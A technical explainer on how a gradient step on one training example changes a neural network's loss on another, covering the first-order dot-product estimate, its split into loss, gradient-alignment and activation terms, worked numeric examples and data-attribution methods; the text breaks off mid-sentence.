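# How a gradient step on one training example changes the loss on another

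## What does it mean for a training step on one example to affect another?

In machine learning, the cross-example effect of a training step is the change it causes in a neural network's loss on an example that the step did not use. Each step adjusts the network using one or a few examples, which also alters its behaviour on other inputs. Some of these side effects allow the network to handle inputs that were not in its training data, while others cause it to forget what it has learned. Simple calculus predicts the size and direction of the effect from two vectors, one for each example. Researchers have used this prediction to study memorisation, forgetting and generalisation in networks from small image classifiers to large language models.

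### Parameters, loss and the gradient step

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. The full list of parameters is written θ, and in a large language model it has billions of entries. Given an input x, such as the pixels of a photograph, the network computes an output f(x), such as a score for a label. A training example pairs an input x with the desired output y, and the loss L measures how far f(x) is from y. A common choice is the squared loss, ½(f(x) − y)², which is zero when the output is correct and grows with the error.

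The gradient of the loss is the list of its derivatives, one for each parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Write g_A for the per-example gradient of an example A, meaning the gradient of A's loss alone. A step of gradient descent on A moves every parameter a short way in the direction that lowers A's loss:

θ′ = θ − η g_A

The learning rate η is a small positive number that sets the length of the step. In practice, training averages the gradient over a batch of examples, and popular optimisers smooth or rescale it before taking the step. *Landscapes and Gradient Descent*, a textbook chapter, points out that all the standard optimisers share the same core operation of evaluating the gradient and stepping in the opposite direction.

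This update does not use a second example, B, but it still affects B because the network uses the same parameters to compute both outputs. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) gave an early account of the consequences in *Distributed Representations*. Suppose a network represents each animal by a pattern of activity over one shared set of units, and we train it on the fact that chimpanzees like onions. Training changes the connections leading out of the chimpanzee pattern. Gorillas have a similar pattern, so the network also becomes more likely to output that gorillas like onions. A network with a separate unit for each animal would need some extra mechanism to generalise this way. When the task is to remember a set of unrelated facts, the same effect is harmful, and Hinton and colleagues called it interference. Orthogonal patterns, which have no overlap in the sense defined below, prevent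 interference altogether, but they also remove the automatic generalisation.

### The first-order estimate

How much does B's loss change? For a small change Δ in the parameters, a Taylor expansion gives

L_B(θ + Δ) = L_B(θ) + g_B·Δ + terms of order ‖Δ‖²

where g_B is the gradient of B's loss at the old parameters. The dot product g_B·Δ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A step on A sets Δ = −η g_A. Substituting this and dropping everything of order η² and higher leaves the first-order estimate:

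change in L_B ≈ −η g_A·g_B

The formula is a sum over parameters. The step changes each parameter by −η times its entry in g_A, and the matching entry in g_B gives the rate at which B's loss changes with that parameter. A parameter that affects the loss on only one of the two examples contributes nothing.

Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, stated that the change in loss on one example after a small step on another is, to first order, the same quantity as the alignment of the two examples' gradients. They called two examples "stiff" when a step on one lowers the loss on both, and measured stiffness in several image classifiers and a language model. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, reached the same formula while developing TracIn, a method that traces a finished network's prediction back to the training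 examples that helped or hurt it. TracIn adds up the estimate over the steps that used each example. Researchers still use the derivation routinely. *GRACE* (2026), a method for choosing reasoning data to train language models on, repeats it almost line for line to score the individual steps of a worked solution.

To first order, the sign of the dot product g_A·g_B determines how a step on A changes B's loss. If it is positive, B's loss falls, which Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018) call transfer in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*. If it is negative, B's loss rises, which is interference. If it is zero, the two gradients are orthogonal and B's loss doesn't change.

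The estimate is symmetric because the order of the two vectors in a dot product makes no difference. From the same starting parameters and with the same learning rate, the estimated change in A's loss from a step on B equals the estimated change in B's loss from a step on A. Riemer and colleagues built their approach to continual learning, where a network is trained on tasks one after another, on this symmetry. Keeping the gradients of different examples from opposing each other protects what the network has already learned from current training, and what it learns now from later training. The symmetry holds for plain gradient descent, but Pruthi and colleagues note that the formula needs changing for optimisers such as Adam, which rescales each parameter's step using a running record of past gradients.

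The symmetry also applies only to absolute amounts. In *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021) asked how far the network's output on one input moves when a step changes its output on another by a fixed amount. The answer is the dot product of the two output gradients divided by the squared length of the gradient for the input whose change is fixed, which changes when the inputs swap places.

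Setting B equal to A gives the self-effect, −η‖g_A‖², where ‖g_A‖ is the length of the gradient. A square cannot be negative, so a small enough step on an example never raises that example's own loss. The gradient's length also limits the step's effect on other examples, because the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. A step on an example with a tiny gradient can therefore have little effect on any other example, while a step on one with a large gradient may have a large effect or none, depending on the gradient cosine, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) uses a bound of this kind to rank training examples by gradient length alone, aiming to find the important ones early.

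### A worked example

A simple example is a linear model with two weights, f(x) = w·x. Both weights start at zero, the loss is the squared loss ½(f(x) − y)², and the learning rate η is 0.1. The gradient is the error times the input, (f(x) − y)x.

Let A have input (1, 2) and target 1. The model outputs 0, so A's loss is 0.5 and its gradient is (−1, −2). The step moves the weights to (0.1, 0.2), which raises A's output to 0.5 and lowers its loss to 0.125. The self-effect is −0.375, while the first-order estimate is −0.1 × 5 = −0.5.

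What happens to B depends on B's input and target. Its loss before the step is 0.5 in every row below.

| B's input | B's target | g_B | g_A·g_B | Estimated change in B's loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (−1, −1) | 3 | −0.3 | −0.255 |
| (1, 1) | −1 | (1, 1) | −3 | +0.3 | +0.345 |
| (2, −1) | 1 | (−2, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, B's output rises from 0 to 0.3 and its loss falls by about half, even though the step was taken on A. In the second row, B has the same input but a different target, so the same change in output increases its loss. In the third row, the inputs are orthogonal, since (1, 2)·(2, −1) = 2 − 2 = 0. The new weights give B an output of 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, the same as before the step, whatever B's target is. The step reduces A's loss by the same amount in all three rows.

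If we swap the roles in the first row and take a step on B, A's loss falls by 0.255, the same amount that B's loss falls after a step on A. But B's gradient is shorter than A's, so the step on B lowers B's own loss by only 0.18, less than it lowers A's.

The estimate is off by 0.045 in each of the first two rows. With η = 0.01, the estimate for the first row is −0.03 and the true change is −0.02955, an error of 0.00045. The error is a hundred times smaller with a step ten times smaller because it is proportional to η². The size of the error in real networks is discussed later.

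For a linear model, the second-order term missing from the first-order estimate is ½(Δ·x_B)², which here is ½ × 0.3² = 0.045. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (Störk, 2026) studies this term for whole tasks, in models that train only a linear layer on top of fixed features. Once such a model has fitted an old task perfectly, the gradient of that task's loss is zero, so the first-order estimate predicts no forgetting. Any forgetting then comes from the second-order term, averaged over the old task's data. Störk proves that this average is zero exactly when the update has no component along the feature directions that the old task uses. If two tasks have orthogonal features, training on one therefore doesn't change the loss on the other, however long it continues. This guarantee doesn't extend to deep networks, because their internal features change during training.

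### Memorisation and generalisation

A network generalises when it has low loss on examples it did not train on. *SoK* (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023), a survey of work on memorisation, gives the standard formal measure, which is the expected loss on a new example from the same source as the training data. Researchers can't compute this expectation directly, so they estimate it on a held-out test set.

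In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) says that a learning algorithm memorises an example's label if the trained model predicts it correctly, but a model trained on the same data without that example probably would not. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, score memorisation as the probability of a correct prediction with the example in the training set minus the probability without it. If those probabilities were 95% and 15%, the score would be 0.8. Measuring the same difference for predictions on another example gives the influence of the first example on the second, so memorisation in this sense is an example's influence on itself. The working definition used here also requires that fitting the example does little to improve predictions on other examples.

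Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, connect these definitions to gradients. They ask why networks that can fit random labels still generalise when the labels are real. They argue that gradient descent exploits any patterns the examples share and, where there are none, fits the examples "case-by-case", so that lowering the loss on one does not lower it on the others.

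They illustrate this with a linear model of six weights, four training examples and one held-out example. In the "random" dataset, each input has one active feature, which no other input shares. In the "real" dataset, each input has its private feature plus a sixth feature common to all five, whose sign always matches the target. At the start of training, the gradients of any two random examples have a dot product of 0, and each gradient has a squared length of 1. In the real dataset, the dot product is 1 and the squared length is 2, so a small step on one example lowers the loss on every other example, including the held-out one, by half as much as it lowers its own. The average gradient over the real training set is four times larger on the shared weight than on any training example's private weight. Full training brings the training loss to zero on both datasets. On the held-out example,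 whose target is −1, the model trained on the real data then outputs −0.8, and the model trained on the random data outputs 0.

This leads to the hypothesis that a step memorises when it has a large effect on the loss of its own example and almost none on the loss of others, and contributes to generalisation when it lowers the loss on many examples at once.

Some evidence suggests that examples with a large self-effect are memorised. Pruthi and colleagues gave a tenth of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a plausible wrong label, trained a network on the set, and ranked the images by self-effect summed over saved checkpoints. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images. Steps on the other images push the network away from a wrong label, so it has to learn that label mostly from steps on the mislabelled image itself. In language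 models, *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) found that memorised sequences align more closely with their own updates than other sequences do, and that the rarely repeated ones among them are roughly orthogonal to the rest of training. A large self-effect doesn't prove memorisation, though, because early in training almost every example has a high loss and a long gradient, including examples that the network would soon have got right without ever training on them.

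The first-order estimate describes one step, whereas Feldman's definition compares two complete training runs. TracIn partly connects the two, because if each step uses one example, the changes that the steps cause in B's loss add up exactly to the total change over the run. But leaving A out of the training set removes A's steps from that sum and also changes the parameters from which every later step begins.

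The most serious complication is that memorised examples can help a model predict other examples. Feldman and Zhang estimated memorisation scores for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by training 2,000 models on random subsets of the data. About 32% of the training images scored 0.3 or higher. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing a random set of the same size lowered it by 2.6. The benefit was often very narrow. Of 1,462 test images that a memorised training image of the same class helped substantially, 1,298 depended on only one such image, and the two pictures usually looked alike. Usynin and colleagues accordingly measure self-influence separately from influence on others. A mislabelled photograph and the only picture of a rare subtype can both have high self-influence, and only their influence on others distinguishes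 them. An average over randomly chosen test examples could easily miss that difference, since a step that helps one image in fifty thousand has almost the same average effect as a step that helps none.

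## How does the effect split into loss, gradient and activation terms?

The first-order estimate gives a single number for each pair of examples. That number may be near zero because the network has already fitted one of the examples, because its outputs on the two inputs depend on different parameters, or because the contributions of its layers cancel. Applying the chain rule twice separates these cases.

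### The loss and the tangent kernel

Take a network whose output f(x) is a single number. The loss depends on the parameters only through this output, so the per-example gradient is a number times a vector:

g_A = L′_A ∇f(x_A)

Here L′_A is the derivative of A's loss with respect to the output, and the output gradient ∇f(x_A) lists the derivative of the output with respect to each parameter. For the squared loss, L′ is the error f − y. Taking the dot product with the same expression for B gives

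g_A·g_B = L′_A L′_B K(A,B), where K(A,B) = ∇f(x_A)·∇f(x_B)

The product L′_A L′_B is the loss-derivative term, and K is the tangent kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. The targets appear only in the loss-derivative term. K depends on the two inputs and the current parameters, so changing B's label does not affect it.

If K is positive, a small step on A moves the outputs on A and B in the same direction. This lowers the loss on B when both outputs are too low or both are too high, which makes the loss-derivative term positive. It raises the loss on B when one output is too low and the other too high, which makes the term negative. With the squared loss, the term is zero when the network fits either example exactly. With the logistic loss, a common choice for yes-or-no classification, the term shrinks as the fit improves but never reaches zero. If the network gives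 the correct answer a probability of 0.99 on both examples, each derivative has size 0.01 and their product has size 0.0001.

In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) used this factoring to compare TracIn with related methods. They wrote the influence of one example on another as a similarity between the two inputs, with a loss factor on each side. For TracIn, the similarity is the tangent kernel. Influence functions, an older method that estimates the effect of removing an example, measure similarity differently, by placing the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives between the two output gradients.

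Jacot and colleagues introduced the tangent kernel in 2018 as the neural tangent kernel, and showed that it stays constant during training in the limit of very wide layers, as *Tensor Programs II* (Yang, 2020) recounts. In that limit, the network behaves like a linear model with ∇f(x) as its input features. The identity above holds even outside this limit, for a network of any size at any moment in training, with K computed from the parameters at that moment.

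### One layer at a time

K is a sum over all parameters, so it is also a sum over layers. Each layer's share is the tangent kernel the network would have if training changed only that layer, as Lou, Mingard and colleagues (2021) point out in *Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks*.

Most parameters are in linear layers, which multiply an input vector a by a weight matrix W to produce z = Wa. Raising the weight W_ij by a tiny amount ε raises z_i by ε a_j. If s_i is the derivative of the network's output f with respect to z_i, then f rises by ε s_i a_j. The derivative of f with respect to W_ij is therefore s_i a_j, and the matrix of these derivatives is the outer product of s and a.

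To compare two examples, multiply their grids entry by entry and add up:

Σ_ij (s_A,i a_A,j)(s_B,i a_B,j) = (Σ_i s_A,i s_B,i)(Σ_j a_A,j a_B,j) = (s_A·s_B)(a_A·a_B)

The double sum factors because i appears only in the sensitivities s and j only in the inputs a. Summing over layers gives the tangent kernel,

K(A,B) = Σ over layers of (s_A·s_B)(a_A·a_B)

and, with the loss derivatives restored, the complete split:

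change in L_B ≈ −η L′_A L′_B Σ over layers of (s_A·s_B)(a_A·a_B)

The first factor in the sum is the gradient-alignment term and the second is the activation term. Lou and colleagues call them the backward and forward kernels, because the network computes s in the backward pass and a in the forward pass. Since the two are multiplied, a layer carries an effect from A to B only if neither is zero. A layer can receive nearly identical activations for two inputs and still carry no effect between them, if the rest of the network depends on the layer's output for only one of them.

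Many layers also add a bias, a trainable constant, to each entry of z. A bias acts like a weight whose input is always 1, so its activation term is 1 for every pair of examples, and the layer's contribution becomes (s_A·s_B)(a_A·a_B + 1). Two examples with orthogonal inputs can therefore still affect each other through the bias. Yeh and colleagues studied a small convolutional network that sorts news articles by topic, in which only 102 of the 21,222 parameters outside the word embeddings were biases. They multiplied the length of each example's gradient by the learning rate and summed over the training data at saved checkpoints. The total was 627,206 for the biases and 559,142 for all the weights. But the biases moved a total distance of 0.74, against 4.37 for the weights, so the examples' effects on the biases had mostly cancelled. Leaving the biases out of the influence calculation made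 it better at finding training examples whose removal changed a given prediction.

### When the terms are zero or negative

At the first layer, the activation term is the dot product of the raw inputs, which can be negative if their entries have mixed signs, as when researchers subtract the average brightness from each image. At later layers, it is the dot product of the features that the network has computed from those inputs. Many networks apply a ReLU between layers, which replaces negative numbers with zero. After a ReLU, every entry of a is zero or more, so the activation term cannot be negative, and it is zero only if no unit is active for both examples. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, usually normalise activations before a linear layer. The normalised activations have both signs, so the activation term can be negative at any depth.

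The gradient-alignment term is zero when the outputs on A and B depend on different entries of z. This happens easily with ReLUs, because a unit that is off has a sensitivity of zero. The term is negative when the same change in z raises one output and lowers the other, which in a ReLU network requires at least two hidden layers. With one hidden layer and output weights v, the sensitivity to unit i is v_i if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, so the product of two examples' sensitivities is v_i² or 0, never negative. With two hidden layers, suppose a first-layer unit feeds two second-layer units through positive weights, and one of these adds to the output while the other subtracts from it. If A activates only the adding unit and B only the subtracting one, increasing the first-layer unit raises A's output and lowers B's.

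A network with one hidden ReLU layer, a single output and non-negative inputs therefore has a tangent kernel that is never negative, so to first order, any interference comes from the loss-derivative term. Deeper networks can also produce interference between two examples whose errors have the same sign.

Liu and Hui (2023) proved in *ReLU soothes the NTK condition number and accelerates optimization* that, in very wide ReLU networks with random weights, the cosine between two inputs' output gradients is an average over layers. Each layer contributes the cosine between its two activation vectors, multiplied by a factor 1 − θ/π for every ReLU layer between it and the output, where θ is the angle between the activations entering that ReLU layer. This factor is the share of the units active for one input that are also active for the other. For two inputs 30° apart, the formula gives an angle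 of about 37° between the output gradients in a network with one hidden layer. Without the ReLU, the angle would stay at 30°. The extra separation comes from units that are active for only one of the inputs, and for similar inputs it increases with depth.

Lou and colleagues used the same kind of theory to explain a pattern in trained networks. In fully connected networks ten layers deep, trained on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, the layer kernels that best matched the labels came from hidden layers rather than the first or last. They hypothesize that activations lose information about how the inputs differ as they pass up through the layers, while sensitivities lose it on the way down, so a layer in between keeps the best balance of the two.

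### A worked example with two layers

Consider the network f(x) = v·ReLU(Wx), where W is the 2 × 2 identity matrix and v = (1, 1). The loss is ½(f − y)² and the learning rate is 0.01. Example A has input (1, 1) and target 3. Example B has input (2, −1) and target 3.

For A, Wx is (1, 1) and the ReLU leaves it unchanged, so the output is 2. For B, Wx is (2, −1) and the ReLU changes it to (2, 0), so the output is also 2. Both outputs are too low by 1, so each loss is 0.5 and the loss-derivative term is (−1)(−1) = 1.

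The top layer multiplies the hidden activations by v, and its z is the output, so s is 1 for both examples. In the bottom layer, the sensitivities are (1, 1) for A and (1, 0) for B, because B's second hidden unit is off.

| Layer | Gradient-alignment term | Activation term | Contribution to K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top (v) | 1 × 1 = 1 | (1, 1)·(2, 0) = 2 | 2 |
| Bottom (W) | (1, 1)·(1, 0) = 1 | (1, 1)·(2, −1) = 1 | 1 |

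The total is K = 3, and the estimated change in B's loss is −0.01 × 1 × 3 = −0.03.

We can check this by taking the step, which moves v to (1.01, 1.01) and adds 0.01 to every entry of W. On B, the first hidden unit's pre-activation rises from 2 to 2.01, and the second's rises from −1 to −0.99, so the second unit stays off. The new output is 1.01 × 2.01 = 2.0301, and B's loss falls to about 0.4704, a change of −0.0296. The step also changes the weights into the second hidden unit, which lowers A's loss but doesn't affect B's.

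If we change B's target to 1, the network, its activations and K = 3 stay the same, but B's output is now too high by 1 and the loss-derivative term is −1. The estimated change in B's loss becomes +0.03, and the exact change is +0.0306. If we instead change B's input to (−1, −1), both hidden units are off and K is zero, so the step on A doesn't change B's loss at all, whatever the target.

### Several outputs

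An image classifier usually has one output for each class. The derivative of the loss with respect to the output is then a vector p, with one entry per class, and the tangent kernel becomes a matrix, with a row for each of A's outputs and a column for each of B's. The dot product of the gradients is

g_A·g_B = p_Aᵀ K(A,B) p_B

The loss derivatives no longer factor out as a single number, because p_A and p_B determine which entries of K contribute and with what sign. Within a layer, these derivatives combine with the sensitivities into a vector δ, the derivative of the loss with respect to z, also known as the backpropagated error. A linear layer contributes (δ_A·δ_B)(a_A·a_B) to g_A·g_B, where the activation term is still a separate factor.

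At the last layer, z is the list of outputs, so δ is p. Classifiers commonly convert their outputs into probabilities and use minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability as the loss. This makes p the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted at the correct class. The product p_A·p_B is never negative when A and B belong to the same class, and it is often negative when they belong to different classes, but it can also be positive. Suppose A belongs to class 1 and B to class 2, and the network gives both of them probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for classes 1, 2 and 3. Then p_A = (−0.9, 0.1, 0.8), p_B = (0.1, −0.9, 0.8), and their dot product is 0.46. If the activation term is positive, a step on A lowers B's loss through the last layer, because lowering the score for class 3 reduces the loss on both examples.

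Some researchers reduce the matrix to a single number so that they again have one similarity score for two inputs. *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (2023) uses the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, which is also the sum of the traces for each layer. The trace omits every entry that links one class's output on A to a different class's output on B, so it measures the overall connection between the two inputs but is not enough to calculate the change in B's loss.

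### Sequences, embeddings and convolutions

A language model applies the same weight matrices at every position of a text. Its gradient for one layer is then a sum of outer products, one for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the dot product of two such sums is a double sum:

Σ over positions t in A and u in B of (δ_A,t·δ_B,u)(a_A,t·a_B,u)

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) derives this form. Two texts of 128 tokens have 16,384 pairs of positions in each layer. A total near zero may mean that the texts have nothing in common, or that positive and negative contributions from many pairs cancel.

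*Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) defines the two factors for a language model's output layer. At each position, the error is the vector of predicted token probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the entry for the actual next token, and the activation is the model's final hidden state. (Work on fine-tuning uses a related split for the probabilities themselves.) To avoid the double sum, the paper splits both vectors at each position into an average over the text and a remainder, then bounds the terms that involve remainders. Using only the averages is therefore accurate when the positions in a text are similar, but can fail when they differ widely.

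The first layer of a language model is an embedding table, which holds one trainable vector for each token in the vocabulary. Looking up a token is the same as multiplying the table by a vector with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. The activation term for a pair of positions is therefore 1 if they hold the same token and 0 otherwise, so Yeh and colleagues write the embedding layer's share of influence as a sum over the words that two texts have in common.

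Such a sum can detect more than shared vocabulary, because the error vectors at the embedding layer have passed back through every layer above and so depend on how the model uses the word in its context. Two texts that both contain "not" can have quite different gradient directions for that word's embedding. Texts with no ordinary words in common are still connected through the special tokens that mark the start and end of every input. In the news-topic network, gradients from different examples had an average cosine of 0.035 at the embedding layer and 0.23 at the last layer. Yeh and colleagues attribute the difference to "shared logic" in the later activations. Scores from the last layer alone, a common shortcut in large models, were worse than scores from the embedding layer at identifying which training examples a prediction depended on.

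A convolutional layer slides one small set of weights across an image. If we cut the input into overlapping patches and treat each patch as an input vector, the convolution becomes the same linear layer applied to each patch. *Neural Tangent Kernel*, a 2022 survey, therefore gives the convolutional kernel as a sum over pairs of positions in the two images. So a patch at the top left of one image can contribute to the effect on a patch at the bottom right of another.

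Yang proves that, in general, a matrix shared across several places in a network contributes a product of the two terms for every pairing of a use on A with a use on B. A recurrent network applies the same weights at each step of a sequence, so it has terms linking, for example, its second step on A to its ninth step on B.

### Computing the terms without storing gradients

Calculating g_A·g_B directly requires both full gradients. For one layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, each gradient has 2,359,296 entries. Training software also normally sums the gradients over a batch without producing the separate ones, so getting them would require processing the examples one at a time.

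The outer-product form avoids this. For a single input vector to the same layer, a and δ together have only 3,840 entries, and ordinary training computes both of them anyway. Wang and colleagues named the resulting method the "ghost dot-product", because it gives the dot product of gradients that the computer never forms. It works as follows:

1. Put the training examples and the example B into one batch, and run the network forwards, keeping each example's input a to every linear layer.
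2. Add up the losses and run one backward pass. An example's z affects only its own loss, so the derivative of the total with respect to that z is the example's own δ.
3. At each layer, compute δ_A·δ_B and a_A·a_B and multiply them, or, for texts, do the same for all pairs of positions and add up.
4. Sum the results over layers.

The method adapts "ghost clipping", which researchers in data privacy use to find the length of each example's gradient (the case B = A). The second step fails if the network has batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics of the whole batch and so makes each example's loss depend on the other examples.

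Wang and colleagues built a method for valuing training data on the ghost dot-product. When they trained the small version of GPT-2, computing the ghost dot-product at every step added little to the training time, while computing separate gradients was more than 30 times slower. The saving shrinks as texts get longer. For two texts of T tokens and a square layer of width d, the ghost calculation needs about 2T²d multiplications, while forming both gradients needs 2Td². For a single pair, it therefore saves arithmetic only when T is smaller than d.

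The same products can fill a table of dot products, one for each pair of examples in a batch. *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness* (Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine, 2025) uses such a table to score how far each example's gradient stands out from the rest of its batch. With GPT-2 and batches of sixteen 128-token texts, the scoring raised the time for a training step from 0.53 to 0.59 seconds. On a network small enough to check by brute force, the scores matched the direct calculation to within 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The ghost method therefore rearranges the sum without adding any approximation of its own.

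The split into two factors requires plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's step by its own number D_ij, so the sum becomes Σ_ij s_A,i a_A,j s_B,i a_B,j / D_ij. This factors only if D_ij is a product of something that depends on i and something that depends on j, which it generally isn't. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the calculation tractable again by replacing Adam's rescaling with a linear approximation.

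### Other ways to divide the same number

The three terms are one way to divide up g_A·g_B, and the division depends on choices unrelated to the examples, such as where the network ends and the loss begins. Many yes-or-no classifiers compute a score and convert it into a probability. If f is the score, as is usual, the derivative of the logistic loss shrinks towards zero as the network fits an example, and K need not shrink. If f is the probability, the derivative of the loss for a positive example approaches −1 instead, and the shrinking factor moves into K, leaving the product unchanged.

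Eichin and colleagues instead split the effect into lengths and an angle. They write the effect of an update on a sequence's loss as minus the product of the length of the sequence's gradient, the length of the update, and the cosine of the angle between the two. They average the sequence's gradient along the path of the step, which makes the result exact. For a small step of plain gradient descent, this becomes −η‖g_A‖‖g_B‖ times the gradient cosine. In the worked example, the lengths are √6 and 3 and the cosine is 0.41, so their product is 3, the dot product of the two gradients.

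With a single output, the loss derivatives affect only the lengths of the gradients and the sign of the cosine. If training on A brings its error from −1 to −0.1 while K stays the same, g_A shrinks tenfold but the cosine stays at 0.41. The cosine therefore measures how related two examples are separately from how much the network still has to learn from either, but it doesn't show whether the relation lies in the activations or in the sensitivities. Eichin and colleagues recover some of that detail by splitting the cosine by layer. They divide each layer's dot product by the product of the full gradients' lengths, so the layers' shares add up to the overall cosine. In the example, the top layer accounts for 0.27 and the bottom layer for 0.14. Another split, by patterns across the whole training set, is useful for studying delayed generalisation.

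Changing the scale of the weights matters more, because it can change K without changing the function the network computes. In the worked example, doubling every entry of W and halving every entry of v leaves the function exactly the same, because a ReLU doubles its output when its input doubles. The hidden activations are now twice as large, which raises the top layer's activation term from 2 to 8. The bottom layer's sensitivities are half as large, which lowers its gradient-alignment term from 1 to 0.25. K rises from 3 to 8.25, and the top layer's share of it rises from 67% to 97%. The cosine also rises, from 0.41 to 0.66.

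From the rescaled starting point, the step on A lowers B's loss by 0.079 instead of 0.030. Two networks that agree on every input can respond differently to the same training example, because gradient descent acts on the parameters, and different parameters can produce the same function.

Rescaling can even change whether a step on one example lowers or raises the loss on another. A further example C has input (1, −2) and target 2. The network outputs 1 for C, and only the first hidden unit is on. The table shows the tangent kernel when we multiply W by a factor c and divide v by c.

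| c | Top layer, A and C | Bottom layer, A and C | K(A,C) | K(A,B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 0.25 | −4 | −3.75 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | −0.25 | 3.75 | 8.25 |

The step on A raises C's loss by 0.038 when c = ½ and lowers it by 0.037 when c = 2. The function before the step is identical in all three rows.

A network's design sets these scales, and so affects the size of the terms. *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) proves that, in ReLU networks with random initial weights, the dot product of two inputs' activations grows in proportion to the width of the layer. A wide layer can therefore have a larger activation term than a narrow one just because it adds up more numbers. Yang compensates by writing each weight matrix as W = ω/√m, where m is the number of inputs to the layer, and training ω. This leaves the network's function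 unchanged but divides each layer's contribution to K by m, which changes the layers' relative shares if they differ in width.

A single term therefore depends on the parameters and the update rule as well as the two examples, and so does any claim that most of an effect passes through the top layer. Comparisons between pairs of examples at the same layer and checkpoint are safer. In the table, multiplying W by c changes the top layer's contribution for every pair by the same factor c², which leaves the order and signs of the contributions unchanged. But ReLU networks also allow a separate factor for each hidden unit, which changes how much each unit counts in the dot product and can reorder the pairs.

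One remedy is to measure each term relative to its typical size over the data. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) does this to find which training images most influenced a generated picture. It averages the outer product of a with itself over the data and places the inverse of that matrix between the two activation vectors. It treats the backpropagated gradients in the same way. If each matrix has an exact inverse, rescaling the hidden units doesn't change the corrected terms, because the matrices change along with the vectors. But the corrected terms then no longer describe a plain gradient step. They would be the same in all three rows of the table, although the step on A raises C's loss in the first row and lowers it in the last.

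## How accurate is the first-order estimate for real steps and whole training runs?

For one short step of plain gradient descent, the first-order estimate is usually accurate to within a few per cent. The optimisers that train modern networks need a different formula. Over a whole training run, even an exact sum of the effects of every step can fail to predict how the network would have turned out if one example had been left out of training.

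### Larger steps

In the two-layer example, a step on A with a learning rate of 0.01 lowered B's loss by 0.0296, compared with an estimate of 0.03. The estimate is less accurate for longer steps from the same starting point.

| η | First-order estimate | With the second-order term | Exact change in B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.30 | −0.265 | −0.262 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.625 | −0.219 |
| 1 | −3 | +0.5 | +4 |

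B's loss starts at 0.5 and a squared loss can't be negative, so the first-order estimates in the last two rows are impossible.

The error comes from curvature. The step moves B's output from 2 to (1 + η)(2 + η), which is 2 + 3η + η². Putting this into the loss gives the exact change for any η up to 1:

−3η + 3.5η² + 3η³ + 0.5η⁴

The first term is the estimate. The second combines the curvature of the loss with the curvature of the output. The squared loss curves upwards as the output moves, which adds ½(3η)² = 4.5η². The output also curves, because it depends on the product of v and W and the step increases both. The resulting extra rise brings B's output closer to its target, which lowers the loss by η².

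For any smooth network, the second-order term is ½η² g_Aᵀ H_B g_A, where H_B is the Hessian of B's loss, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to every pair of parameters. When the estimate is negative and this term is positive, B's loss falls by less than predicted, and a long enough step may raise it. In the example, B's output reaches its target at η ≈ 0.30, and B's loss is higher than before the step once η exceeds about 0.56. A's loss is higher than before for any η above about 0.28, so a learning rate that lowers A's loss does not raise B's here. In other cases it might, because B's loss can curve more sharply than A's.

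ReLUs cause a further error that adding higher-order terms can't fix. At η = 1, the second hidden unit's pre-activation on B reaches zero, and a longer step turns the unit on. While the unit is off, small changes to its incoming weights don't affect B's loss, so the loss's derivatives of every order with respect to those weights are zero, and a Taylor expansion can't predict the effect of the unit turning on.

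In trained networks the steps are short enough for these errors to stay small. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues compared the estimate with the actual change in loss, step by step, for 100 test images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The correlation was 0.978, where 1 is a perfect rising line. However, they had chosen low learning rates and large batches for this network, and the correlation would be the same if every estimate were too large by the same factor. Wang and colleagues measured the error directly on GPT-2. After they discarded the most extreme fifth of the cases, the average error was below 5% at a learning rate of 0.001 and below 10% at 0.0001. Adding the second-order term brought it below 2% and 4%, respectively. The error should shrink with the learning rate, and they attribute the apparent increase at the lower rate to dividing by tiny changes in loss. Their formula assumes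 plain gradient steps, although they trained the network with AdamW.

### What batches and AdamW change

With a batch of b examples, the step uses the average gradient, so A contributes −(η/b) g_A·g_B to the first-order change in B's loss, and the contributions of the examples add up. The second-order effects don't add up this way, because the second-order term includes products of different examples' gradients. In the two-layer example with η = 0.1, a step on one copy of A lowers B's loss by 0.262. But if a batch holds ten copies of A and the optimiser sums their gradients instead of averaging them, the step moves the parameters as far as a single copy would with η = 1, and raises B's loss by 4.

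To divide such a joint result, Wang and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that credits each member of a group with what it adds, averaged over all the subsets it could join. They call the method In-Run Data Shapley, because it applies the rule to each step of a single training run. To first order, an example's value is its own term in the sum. To second order, it also receives

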